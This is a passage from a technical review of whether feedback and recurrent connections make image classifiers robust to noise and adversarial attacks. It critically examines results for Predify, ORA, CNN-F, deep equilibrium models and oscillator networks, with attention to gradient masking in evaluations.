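    drive      = F_n(state[n-1])      # block below, already updated
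    prediction = decoded[n]           # from block n+1, last round
                                      # (zero for the top block)
    state[n]   = 0.8*drive + 0.1*prediction
                 + 0.1*state[n] - 0.01*gradient[n-1]
    decoded[n-1]  = decoder_n(state[n])
    gradient[n-1] = slope of the error in decoded[n-1]
                    with respect to state[n]
```

The raw gradient would be tiny because the error is an average over all the values in the block below. Predify therefore multiplies the gradient by $K/\sqrt{C}$, where $K$ is the number of those values and $C$ is how many of them a single unit helps to predict.

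With these weights the feedback makes only a small correction. Suppose the drive is 10, the prediction is 6 and both stay fixed. If we ignore error correction, a state that starts at 10 moves to 9.6, then 9.56, and settles there. In general it settles at

$$\frac{\beta \times \text{drive} + \lambda \times \text{prediction}}{\beta+\lambda}$$

so the prediction gets one-ninth of the total weight. Memory affects how fast the state settles but not where. In the Rao–Ballard example with the same two numbers, the estimate went all the way to 6.8. That model has no separate feedforward term, and all the evidence from below arrives as prediction errors. Setting $\beta$ to zero in Predify recovers the original scheme, but Choksi and colleagues found that the feedforward term made training more stable.

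### Gains under noise

The first test added Gaussian noise to the ImageNet validation pictures and compared accuracy at step 0 with accuracy at step 15.

| Noise (standard deviation) | VGG16, step 0 | VGG16, step 15 | EfficientNetB0, step 0 | EfficientNetB0, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6% | 71.5% | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 57.7% | 56.2% |
| 0.75 | 16.7% | 18.5% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
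| 1 | 5.6% | 7.1% | 17.0% | 23.6% |

Feedback helped both networks under heavy noise, but the gains were small compared with the accuracy lost to the noise. With feedback, EfficientNetB0 was about two percentage points less accurate on clean pictures and still slightly less accurate at a noise level of 0.5. The theory predicts this for a network that gives its predictions the same weight at every noise level.

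Choksi and colleagues also found that, in every block of both networks, the loop moved the response to a noisy picture closer to the response to the clean version, which the network was not given during the test. The images produced by the lowest decoder also moved closer to the clean pictures. The researchers describe this as a projection towards the learned manifold, meaning the range of activity patterns that natural images produce.

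I think the evidence for that explanation is weaker than it looks. At the highest noise level in the table, VGG16's reconstruction error fell by 6% and its accuracy rose by 1.5 points, while EfficientNetB0's error fell by less than 1% and its accuracy rose by 6.6 points. Cleaner reconstructions evidently don't drive the gain. Noisy and clean responses could also converge because feedback makes all responses more alike, including responses to different objects. Measuring how far apart the responses to different objects remain would test this.

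### Nineteen corruptions

Choksi's team then tested the networks on 19 corruptions from ImageNet-C, the 15 standard ones and four extras. With the weights from the first experiments, feedback lowered the error on the four kinds of additive noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle) but did not improve the mean corruption error.

The mean improved only after the team tuned the weights. They chose the weights that worked best on images with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.5), using 2,000 images for VGG16 and 4,050 for EfficientNetB0, and then tested the networks on all 19 corruptions. In VGG16, tuning raised the prediction's share relative to the drive from 11% to about 20% in the lower blocks. In EfficientNetB0, the tuned share was 26% in the fifth block and 13% or less in the others. The best balance therefore differs between networks and between blocks of the same network, and there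 is no rule yet for finding it without a search.

Feedback also lowered the mean corruption error of a version of EfficientNetB0 that had already been made robust by training on adversarial images, so the method can be useful even for networks that are already robust.

Predictive feedback was harder to apply to ResNets. It made them more robust to noise when the researchers tuned the weights separately for each type of noise, but they struggled to find one setting that worked for all types. This is a serious limitation because many vision networks use the same skip connections.

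### The attack test

For the adversarial test, Choksi and colleagues picked 1,000 validation pictures that the network classified correctly at every time step, so that a change in ordinary accuracy between steps would not be mistaken for a change in robustness. The attacks were targeted, meaning they had to produce one particular wrong answer, and each picture had the same target at all steps. Two of the attacks used gradients, as PGD does. A third, HopSkipJump, uses only the network's answers, and the team ran it on 100 pictures with EfficientNetB0.

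On average, the attacks succeeded less often at later steps, although the trend reversed for some perturbation sizes. The attacker needed a slightly larger perturbation to fool the network after feedback than before it. Choksi and colleagues say their networks "remain far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses", which they attribute to avoiding adversarial training and not tuning the feedback weights for each attack.

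Even the modest improvement is uncertain. Each step makes the unrolled network deeper, which can cause gradient masking. The HopSkipJump result is some evidence against this, but it comes from only 100 pictures and one network. The pictures were also limited to those the network classifies correctly at every step, which excludes any that the feedback itself causes it to misclassify. The attacks were targeted, which is harder than causing any wrong answer, so their success rates aren't comparable with the robust accuracies on RobustBench.

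### Learning how much to rely on feedback

If the right balance depends on the noise, the network can learn it. Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, used the same update rule and froze all the connection weights. They then adjusted only the weights of the rule's four terms to minimise classification errors, separately for each type and level of noise. If feedback were useless, its weight should have gone to zero.

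The weight of the feedback term grew with the noise in a small network with three convolutional layers, in an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and in EfficientNetB0 on ImageNet. The weight of the error-correction term grew too. In the two deeper networks, feedback was strongest in the first or second block and close to zero in the highest ones.

The small network allowed the more careful comparisons:

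- Alamia and colleagues trained four feedforward controls on clean images, one with the same layout and others with larger filters, more features or more layers. The networks with feedback beat all four at every level of noise.
- Decoders trained to reconstruct activity gave better results under noise than decoders trained for classification.
- Removing the feedback term lowered accuracy under heavy noise, especially Gaussian noise.
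- Under targeted attacks, networks with strong feedback needed larger perturbations to fool them. Error correction on its own gave no protection, and adding it to feedback made the network slightly easier to fool, perhaps because the errors it passes upwards include the attacker's perturbation.

The deeper networks gained more when the researchers could adjust more values. Using one set of weights for the whole ResNet gave a consistent but marginal improvement, while using a separate set for each block gave an average improvement of about 6% at the highest noise level. In EfficientNetB0, separate sets raised accuracy by more than 20% under the heaviest Gaussian noise and more than 15% under the heaviest salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

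Alamia and colleagues interpret the strong feedback in the lower blocks as high-level expectations shaping low-level features. That doesn't fit well with their finding that the higher blocks take in almost no feedback, because little information about what the object is can then reach the third block, which generates the prediction for the second. Local smoothing is a simpler explanation. A decoder trained on clean pictures probably produces a smoothed version of the activity below it, and mixing that in would remove grain whether or not the network recognizes the object. Smoothing would also explain why Predify, before tuning, helped with additive noise but not with corruptions in general. Replacing the decoders with a fixed blur would be an easy way to test this.

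### Does tuning on the test noise inflate the benefit?

The reported benefit of feedback is almost certainly overstated if it means accuracy on noise that the network has not met before. Alamia's networks had the balance between feedforward and feedback signals set for the exact type and level of noise they were then tested on. The ImageNet-C rules forbid training on the test corruptions to avoid this problem, since in real use, such as with a camera in fog, the level of corruption is not given in advance.

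Each block has only three free values (the memory weight follows from the others), which makes 15 for the ResNet and 24 for EfficientNetB0. That is too few to memorise pictures, so overfitting in the usual sense is a minor worry. But it is enough to adapt a network to a type of noise, and the feedforward networks were not tuned on the noise at all. A fair control would give the original network a similar number of adjustable values, such as a gain for each block, and tune them on the same noisy pictures. Without that control, we cannot tell how much of the 20% improvement in EfficientNetB0 comes from feedback and how much comes from adapting to the noise.

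The tuning in Predify is a milder case. Choksi and colleagues chose the weights using one level of Gaussian noise, then tested them on 19 corruptions, most of which look nothing like Gaussian noise. The 19 did include Gaussian noise and three similar corruptions, so a mean without those four would measure generalisation better. Even so, the test does measure generalisation, unlike tests where the weights are tuned on each noise separately, and the ResNet results suggest that it is also much harder.

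The finding that networks rely more on feedback as noise increases holds up better, because tuning at each noise level is the right method for finding the best balance. It also agrees with the theory, in which a prediction deserves more weight as the evidence gets worse. A network that estimates the noise from the picture and sets the balance itself is still missing. Alamia and colleagues suggest that attention might do this in the brain, but they did not build such a mechanism.

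### Reconstruction as a mask

Predify blends predictions into a network's activity, but a reconstruction can also guide which parts of a picture a network ignores. Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky (2024), in *The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition*, used this approach in ORA, a model they first described in *Reconstruction-guided attention improves the robustness and shape processing of neural networks* (2022). ORA's forward and feedback weights train together on clean images to classify and reconstruct each picture, so it is not a retrofit.

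ORA represents each category with a separate group of units, called a slot. For a digit, it works as follows:

1. An ordinary convolutional network processes the picture and activates the ten slots, one for each digit.
2. A decoder draws the digit that the most active slot represents.
3. Every pixel of the drawing that is brighter than a threshold becomes part of a mask, and the model suppresses everything outside it.
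4. The model processes the masked picture again, and repeats the cycle until it is confident or has made five passes.

Within each pass, ORA also weakens the connections from features to any slot whose reconstruction matches the input image poorly. Ahn and colleagues call this feature binding.

They tested the model on MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to handwritten digits. The table compares the model with convolutional networks that use the same encoder, the part that processes the picture.

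| Encoder | Convolutional network | ORA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 81.9% | 91.8% |

In the main comparison, the best version of ORA scored 91.8% and the best plain network scored 88.9%. With the small encoder, ORA had no advantage, although it had more than twice as many parameters. With the large encoder, it led by ten points, partly because the plain ResNet-18 overfitted the clean digits. Ahn and colleagues did not find this overfitting in ORA, so some of its lead may come from training on reconstruction as well as classification.

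Their ablations help separate the two. Removing the mask from the ResNet-18 version lowered accuracy by more than six points, so much of the benefit comes from feedback during recognition. Removing feature binding had no significant effect on accuracy but made the model take more passes. The mask helped most in fog, where it corrected up to 40% of wrong first answers, compared with about 6% on average. ORA usually needed only one or two passes.

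ORA sometimes joins specks of noise into a stroke and reads a 4 as a 9, a mistake one would expect from a system that relies on its own guesses. When 184 people compared wrong answers from ORA and the convolutional network, they judged ORA's to be more plausible as human errors. The number of passes ORA made also correlated with how long people took to recognise the same digits, though only at 0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variation.

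Digits are unusually easy to mask because they are bright strokes on a black background. Ahn and colleagues also tested ORA on photographs from 16 ImageNet categories, using a ResNet-50 encoder. Under strong corruption, ORA was on average more than seven points better than a plain ResNet-50, and up to 35 points better on Gaussian noise, but it did worse on pixelated pictures. They trained each network only once. ORA also had nearly three times as many parameters, and it learned to reconstruct objects using outlines from a separate segmentation model, which the plain network never received. The photograph results are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of feedback than the digit ablations.

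### Vision transformers

All the retrofits so far used convolutional networks, but many current vision models are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each one as a token, a list of numbers. In every layer, the tokens exchange information through self-attention. An extra class token gathers information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that token after the last layer.

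Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2024), in *RecViT*, fed the class token from the top of a small pretrained transformer back to the bottom, so that the second pass starts with a summary of the first. This adds no parameters. But they trained all the weights with the loop running, so the first pass is no longer the original network and comparing the two passes doesn't show what feedback would add to that network. RecViT also has no decoder and doesn't predict lower-layer activity.

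Pócoš and colleagues tested the network on adversarial images that they had made against three convolutional networks. On cat and dog photographs that fooled all three, the plain loop raised accuracy from 10.7% to between 11.8% and 13.1%, depending on the training method. Accuracy rose more when the network received a blurred picture on the first pass and the sharp one on the second. Blurring can weaken an adversarial perturbation by itself, so they also trained a transformer without a loop on blurred pictures and averaged its answers to the same two inputs.

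| Network | Pets, clean | Pets, adversarial | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 88.8% | 10.7% | 97.6% | 45.8% |
| Blur, no loop | 86.2% | 18.2% | 97.5% | 51.0% |
| Blur and loop, trained on the last answer | 87.0% | 18.9% | 97.4% | 43.9% |
| Blur and loop, trained on both answers | 85.3% | 20.5% | 96.5% | 67.7% |

Blur accounts for most of the improvement on the pet photographs. On CIFAR-10, the loop added nearly 17 points beyond the gain from blur, but only when training penalised mistakes on both passes. When training penalised only mistakes in the last answer, the network did worse with the loop than without it. None of the attacks targeted the recurrent network directly, so these figures show only that attacks on convolutional networks transfer to it less well.

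An earlier transformer comes closer to predictive coding. Shi, Darrell and Wang (2023), in *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis*, gave every layer a decoder that predicts the activity of the layer below. After a first pass, the network keeps the output tokens that best match a learned query and sends them down through the decoders. It then makes a second pass with the decoders' outputs added to each self-attention layer. As in Predify, the reconstruction error trains only the decoders, because Shi and colleagues found that forcing the forward features to support reconstruction harmed classification. But the classification loss trains the whole network with the feedback active.

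On ImageNet-C, this feedback lowered the mean corruption error of a tiny transformer from 71.1 to 66.7, of a small one from 54.6 to 51.6 and of a base-sized one from 49.3 to 48.3. The benefit shrank as the network grew, so feedback may help much larger current models little. In the tiny network, about half of the gain remained when the researchers left out the reconstruction loss, so learning to predict lower layers contributed to the gain. However, the second pass roughly doubled the computation, and Shi and colleagues did not compare the network with a feedforward one that used as much computation.

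In *Contextual Feedback Loops*, Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024) also added feedback to larger transformers, with up to 682 million parameters. They compressed the network's output into a short summary and sent it back to every layer. They trained everything end to end and measured accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures, but didn't test robustness. One round of feedback raised accuracy by 1.3 points at each of three model sizes. Second and third rounds reduced the gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network keeps refining its answer.

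Choksi and colleagues froze VGG16, added decoders and measured its robustness step by step. No published work appears to have done the same for a current vision transformer. Calhas and Oliveira's 2025 feedback models still used ResNets trained from scratch. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) describes models inspired by predictive coding as still limited to small or specialised tasks, partly because they are hard to optimise and inefficient at scale.

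More recent work corrects trained classifiers with diffusion models, which are generative models that produce images by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion-TTA* (2023) uses a pretrained diffusion model to adjust a classifier's weights for each test picture, so it is closer to learning than to feedback during recognition. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) leaves the classifier unchanged, as Predify does. One diffusion process cleans the picture while another refines the category scores, and each guides the other. In most settings this was more robust than cleaning the picture first and then classifying it, which suggests that letting the provisional scores guide the cleaning adds robustness beyond what cleaning alone provides.

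## Tests against adversarial attacks

Robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, is only an upper bound on a network's true robustness. Recurrent and feedback connections can cause it to overstate that robustness by a wide margin through gradient masking, which makes adversarial images harder for the attack to find but does not remove them. The tests on Predify and on Greco and colleagues' networks do not settle whether the measured robustness is real, because Predify's gains were small and Greco's team used one-step perturbations made for a different network.

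### How a loop can blind an attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can make the attacker's gradients uninformative, and all three can occur in a network with loops.

The first is repetition. To attack a recurrent network, the attacker works out how a change in the image affects the answer, which means multiplying together the slopes of all the steps in between. In a long chain, the product can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The update $h \leftarrow 1.5h - 0.5h^3$, with attractors at 1 ("cat") and −1 ("dog"), shows how this happens. Each step has slope $1.5 - 1.5h^2$, which approaches zero as the state settles. From a starting state of 0.2, the figures are:

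| Steps | State | Slope of the final state with respect to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 0.99997 | 0.003 |
| 8 | almost exactly 1 | 0.0000003 |

Lowering the starting value by slightly more than 0.2 moves it past the boundary and changes the answer to "dog", provided the network runs long enough to settle. The network is no safer at step 8 than at step 4, but by step 8 the gradient an attacker would use to find this weakness is nearly zero. Attacks such as PGD use only the gradient's sign, so they can still work when its values are small, but not when the computer has rounded them to zero. The problem is milder in networks that receive the image again at every step, because the last step then gives the gradient a short path back to the pixels.

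The second cause is an operation with no useful gradient. ORA, for example, masks out every pixel whose reconstruction falls below a threshold. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the gradient through it is zero, even though a slightly larger change could switch part of the mask on or off.

Third, if a network starts from a random state or silences random units, the gradient from one run may point in the wrong direction for the next.

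Athalye and colleagues also worked out a remedy for each:

- For operations without a useful slope, the attacker runs the network normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a step merely cleans up the image, so that its output is close to its input, the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing. The method is called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation).
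- For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation, or EOT.
- For long chains, the attacker can sometimes search over a different set of variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the resulting images unchanged and the gradient no longer has to pass through it.

### The warning signs

An attacker who knows everything about a network can do whatever a less informed attacker can, and an attack with many steps can do whatever a one-step attack can. When test results break this ordering, the stronger attack has gone wrong. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of this:

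- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which does not use the network's gradients, succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which does.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger perturbation budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

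"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" attacked nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which were meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to 9% or less, and that of the seventh to 55%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training.

A network that shows any of these signs has probably been tested badly. As Athalye and colleagues acknowledge, the tests may also have missed adversarial images when none of the signs appear.

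### Nine iterating defences, tested again

Most of those defences had no loops in the sense used here. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) offers a closer comparison, because it re-tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure while classifying. Some repeatedly adjust the image before passing it to an ordinary network, and others adjust the network's activity. Most are added to a fixed network, so the table also gives that network's accuracy on its own. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except in the second row (2/255).

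| What the defence does while classifying | Reported | Re-tested | Fixed network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets activity flow towards a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects the activity of each layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Adjusts the image to lower confidence in every class | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Adjusts the image to raise confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
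| Adjusts the image until altered copies get the same answer | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Adjusts the image in one step, using a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Adjusts the image until a detector finds it clean | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Adjusts the image to restore its natural structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The reported robustness of every defence was too high, by 5 to 52 percentage points and by 22 on average. Four defences made the underlying network less robust than it was without them. The generative model gave the clearest gain, raising a network's robustness from zero to 33.7%, though a better attack could lower that figure too.

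The first two rows matter most for recurrent vision. The defence that lets activity flow towards a stable state is an application of the attractor idea. Its original test used AutoAttack to make adversarial images for the fixed network, then showed them to the defended one. But AutoAttack returns the original image unchanged whenever it fails, so most of the images in the test were clean. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred images that were pushed as far as possible towards a mistake, whether or not they fooled the fixed network, accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

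The second defence resembles predictive coding. It compresses each layer's activity to a few dimensions, reconstructs it, and then adds corrections that reduce the reconstruction error. Its designers had argued that nobody could attack the whole procedure because its gradients were too hard to compute. Croce's team let the defence find its corrections, held those fixed, and took the gradient of the final pass only. An attack using this crude approximation cut accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD cut it to 5.6%.

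No single attack worked best against all nine defences, so a standard test suite can't establish whether an iterating network is robust. Croce and colleagues recommend transferring adversarial images from the underlying fixed network, trying black-box attacks, attacking the complete system, and averaging over any randomness or switching it off. They also recommend building a defence-specific attack, which should do better than the generic ones.

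The accuracy of the detector in the seventh row depends heavily on what the images were made to attack. It was 56.0% on images made to attack the fixed network, seemingly a gain of nearly seven points, but 43.8% on images made to attack the whole system, a loss of more than five.

A more recent predictive coding defence has been tested only against attacks that did not take it into account. In *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024) passed adversarial images through a predictive coding network, which altered them as it settled, and then gave them to an ordinary classifier. On handwritten digits, the classifiers' accuracy on these images rose from 0% to between 81% and 84%. However, the main test used only images that the predictive coding network could classify correctly when they were clean. Many small alterations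 will also disrupt a perturbation made for the classifier alone, so the result gives little idea of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

### CNN-F and self-consistency

The best-known attempt to gain adversarial robustness from top-down feedback is CNN-F (convolutional neural network with feedback). In *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) built it around a generative model that runs the classifier's layers in reverse, from a category down to image features.

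The model links three things: the features $h$ that the first few layers extract from the image, the category $y$, and a set of latent variables $z$. The latent variables record details that the category alone leaves out, such as which units were active and which position held the largest value when the network shrank a feature map. The three estimates are self-consistent if each is the most probable one given the other two:

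$$\hat y = \arg\max_y p(y\mid \hat h,\hat z),\quad \hat h = \arg\max_h p(h\mid \hat y,\hat z),\quad \hat z = \arg\max_z p(z\mid \hat h,\hat y)$$

On a familiar, clean picture, the first pass should already come close to satisfying all three conditions. An adversarial picture may have features that push the classifier towards "dog" without looking like the features a dog would generate. The network looks for a consistent set as follows:

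1. An ordinary forward pass gives a first set of category scores and latent variables.
2. The generative pathway uses them to produce its own version of the features, $g$.
3. The network moves its features part of the way towards that version, $\hat h \leftarrow \hat h + \eta(g-\hat h)$, and makes a similar adjustment in the layers above.
4. It runs the forward pass again from the adjusted features. Where the feedback to a unit is negative, the unit's input changes sign before the usual step that removes negative values.
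5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues used a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and two rounds of feedback. If the generated features stayed the same, two steps would close only 19% of the gap between the original features and the generated ones, so the feedback leaves most of the original evidence in place.

The study combined the feedback with adversarial training and compared the result with an adversarially trained network without feedback. The attacks targeted either the first pass alone or the whole loop. They used PGD and SPSA, a black-box method that estimates the gradient by trying many small random changes. The network's answer was taken either from the last round or from an average over all rounds. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255.

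| Attack | No feedback | CNN-F, last round | CNN-F, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.3% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| PGD on the whole loop | – | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.6% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| SPSA on the whole loop | – | 51.5% | 58.8% |
| Images made for the network without feedback | – | 66.2% | 67.1% |

With each network scored by its worst result, feedback raised robust accuracy from 42.3% to 48.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the gain was only 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

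The worst result for CNN-F comes from an attack that ignores the feedback. This is a warning sign, because an attack on the whole loop targets the final answer, while an attack on the first pass targets an intermediate answer that the network may later revise. If the gradients were informative, attacking the whole loop should work at least as well. Huang's team give two reasons why it doesn't. They had to approximate the gradient of the sign-switching units, and unrolling the loop makes the network several times deeper. Athalye's team had described both among the causes of gradient masking two years earlier.

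In other versions of the network, the discrepancy was much larger. When the feedback reached two blocks further down and the network averaged its answers, accuracy was 45.6% under PGD on the first pass and 67.4% under PGD on the whole loop. Huang and colleagues suggest using these versions when an attacker can't see the intermediate answers, but an attacker with a copy of the network can choose the more effective attack.

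The SPSA results raise a further doubt about CNN-F's robustness. The network without feedback was 42.3% accurate under PGD and 66.6% under SPSA, so PGD was far more effective, as expected when the gradient is informative. When the attacks targeted the whole loop of CNN-F, with the answer taken from the last round, accuracy was 49.4% under PGD and 51.5% under SPSA, so the true gradient was hardly more useful than a rough estimate from random changes. Under SPSA, CNN-F was also 15 points less accurate than the network without feedback. A better attack on the loop might therefore entirely remove the advantage CNN-F showed under PGD.

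Huang and colleagues did more checking than most, with a black-box attack, transferred images and three training runs. They did not run AutoAttack, which appeared in the same year, or average the gradient over the rounds, a method that later helped Croce's team break one of the nine defences. Their worst-case figure is the lowest average accuracy under any single attack, so an attacker who tried every attack on each picture would succeed more often.

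The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback loop. CNN-F was trained on both clean and adversarial images and learned to generate the clean features from adversarial ones. This differs from standard adversarial training and could account for part of the 6.6 points. Giving the control the same mixture of images and switching off CNN-F's feedback at test time would help separate the effect of the training from that of the feedback.

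### Networks that run until they settle

Deep equilibrium models take recurrence to its limit. Such a model has one layer, $f$, which receives the image $x$ along with its own previous output, and its answer depends on the state $z^*$ at which further updates would change nothing:

$$z^* = f(z^*;x)$$

The model usually finds this state with a general-purpose equation solver, which is faster than repeating the layer many times. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) reports that deep equilibrium models alone are not robust to attacks, and that researchers usually add adversarial training or some other technique. Researchers had expected these models to resist small changes to the image because the state acts as a local attractor.

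They are also awkward to attack properly. The usual gradient comes from the equilibrium equation and skips the path the solver took:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\left(I-\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

With a single unit, the first two factors reduce to $b/(1-c)$, where $b$ is the layer's sensitivity to the image and $c$ is its sensitivity to its own state. This is the shift in the resting state that the theory predicts. But the formula is correct only if the solver has reached the equilibrium. If the solver stops early, the attacker gets the gradient for a state the network would have reached later.

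Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found that adversarial training made the models need more solver steps to settle, and some no longer settled within the usual number. Under standard PGD attacks, the intermediate states always gave more accurate answers than the final one. Stopping the solver early could therefore make a model appear more robust only because the attack had not targeted the earlier states.

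To close this loophole, they estimated the gradient at each intermediate state in two ways. One updates a gradient estimate alongside the solver as the state changes. The other applies the layer a few more times to an intermediate state and computes the gradient through those extra steps. The attacker can then target an early state or average the gradients over the whole path.

Under these stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained equilibrium models were as robust as ordinary deep networks with similar numbers of parameters, or somewhat more so. This is one of the better-tested results for any recurrent design, because the attacks used the computations inside the recurrent loop. It suggests that recurrence and adversarial training are compatible, but the robustness still depends on the training. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training reduced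 a very small equilibrium model's clean accuracy from 78% to 55%.

### Coupled oscillators

The strongest recent result for a recurrent network comes from Oscillatory Predictive Learning, a method that uses no adversarial training. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reports that it reached 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255.

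For comparison, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 53.44% for the 98 adversarially trained models that RobustBench lists for the same task. The best of them, a very large network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, reaches 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. If the new figure holds up, a small network trained on ordinary pictures has matched the best result from adversarial training.

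The network consists of artificial Kuramoto oscillatory neurons, or AKOrN. Each unit is an arrow of length one. In the main version it has two dimensions, so it works like a clock hand whose angle carries the information. At every step, three influences turn the hand: a learned rotation of its own, a drive from the image, and a pull from other hands nearby. In simplified notation, the update for oscillator $i$ is

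$$x_i \leftarrow \text{normalise}\Big(x_i + \gamma\Big[\Omega_i x_i + \text{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(y_i + \sum_j J_{ij}x_j\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

where $\Omega_i$ sets the rotation, $y_i$ is the drive, $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the pull from oscillator $j$ and $\gamma$ is the step size. The projection keeps only the part of the pull that turns the hand, and normalising restores its length to one. If a perturbation disturbs a few hands, their neighbours can pull them back into line.

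The network has three blocks of oscillators, each run for three steps. Oscillators are coupled only to others in the same layer, so the recurrence is lateral and there is no top-down feedback. The method is called "predictive" because, before training on labels, the network learns to predict its representation of one altered version of a picture from another version. It makes no such predictions during recognition, so the result is not evidence for predictive coding as a way of processing images.

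Habibi and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately. They used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, averaging each gradient over 20 runs because the oscillators start at random angles.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.0% | 0.2% |
| Oscillators alone | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| Oscillators with predictive pretraining | 86.8% | 76.6% |

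Pretraining does nothing for an ordinary network here, so whatever the attacks are measuring comes mainly from the oscillators.

Several checks count against gradient masking. Accuracy fell steadily as PGD took more steps, from 79.8% after 10 to 76.1% after 100. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 81.8%, so it was less successful than the gradient attacks, as expected without masking. A similar network without the random starting angles scored 85.3% on clean images and 76.8% under attack, so randomness doesn't explain the robustness. The network also lost only about four percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all corruptions and severities. These corruptions, such as fog, don't depend on the network's gradients, so masking can't explain the small drop.

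The transfer test suggests the opposite. Habibi's team made adversarial images for a ResNet-50 and showed them to the oscillator network, whose accuracy fell to 70.6%. An attack made without access to the network thus lowered its accuracy six points more than one with full access, which is the second of the five warning signs. Habibi's team acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.6%, below that of the best adversarially trained model.

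The results on transferred images also cast doubt on the benefit of pretraining. It raised the oscillators' accuracy by 11.7 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.5 points (from 67.1% to 70.6%) under transfer. For the oscillators alone, AutoAttack was the stronger attack, as expected. Pretraining may therefore have made the network somewhat more robust and its gradients harder to follow.

The robustness also depends, surprisingly, on the number of dimensions in each oscillator. When this was raised from two to four, clean accuracy rose to 92.1% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that a perturbation can do little to two-dimensional oscillators because they have to agree on a single angle, and that it can do more in four dimensions. Alternatively, both versions may be fragile, with only the four-dimensional one having gradients good enough for an attack to reveal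 it. Testing the two-dimensional network on adversarial images made for the four-dimensional one would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report this test.

When each block ran for five recurrent steps instead of three, clean accuracy fell to 65.4% and robust accuracy to 54.1%. In a search over training settings, two runs listed with identical settings scored 75.9% and 30.1% under attack. The five runs behind the main result, which used slightly different settings, varied by less than a percentage point.

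No independent re-test appears to have been published. Given what happened to the nine defences that Croce's team examined, the number is likely to fall, though probably not to zero, since the transfer, black-box and corruption results suggest some real stability. The most informative next tests would be the full AutoAttack on the version without randomness, which the paper doesn't report, and a transfer attack using images from other oscillator networks, which are likely to fool the model more often than images from a ResNet.

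### More iterations in a motion task

If extra iterations themselves give protection, running the same network for longer should make it harder to fool. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with motion instead of object recognition, using short rendered videos of an object flying towards the viewer. A small decoder, trained on each network's activity, judged whether the object would hit or miss. The attacker could change the object's surface texture, and the renderer applied that change consistently across all frames.

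One of the networks was RAFT, which estimates how each part of an image moves between two frames and refines its estimate by applying the same update repeatedly. The researchers ran it for 1, 6 or 12 iterations. They scored robustness as the average accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes, so a score of 1 would mean no mistakes at any of those sizes.

| Attack | 1 iteration | 6 iterations | 12 iterations |
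|---|---|---|---|
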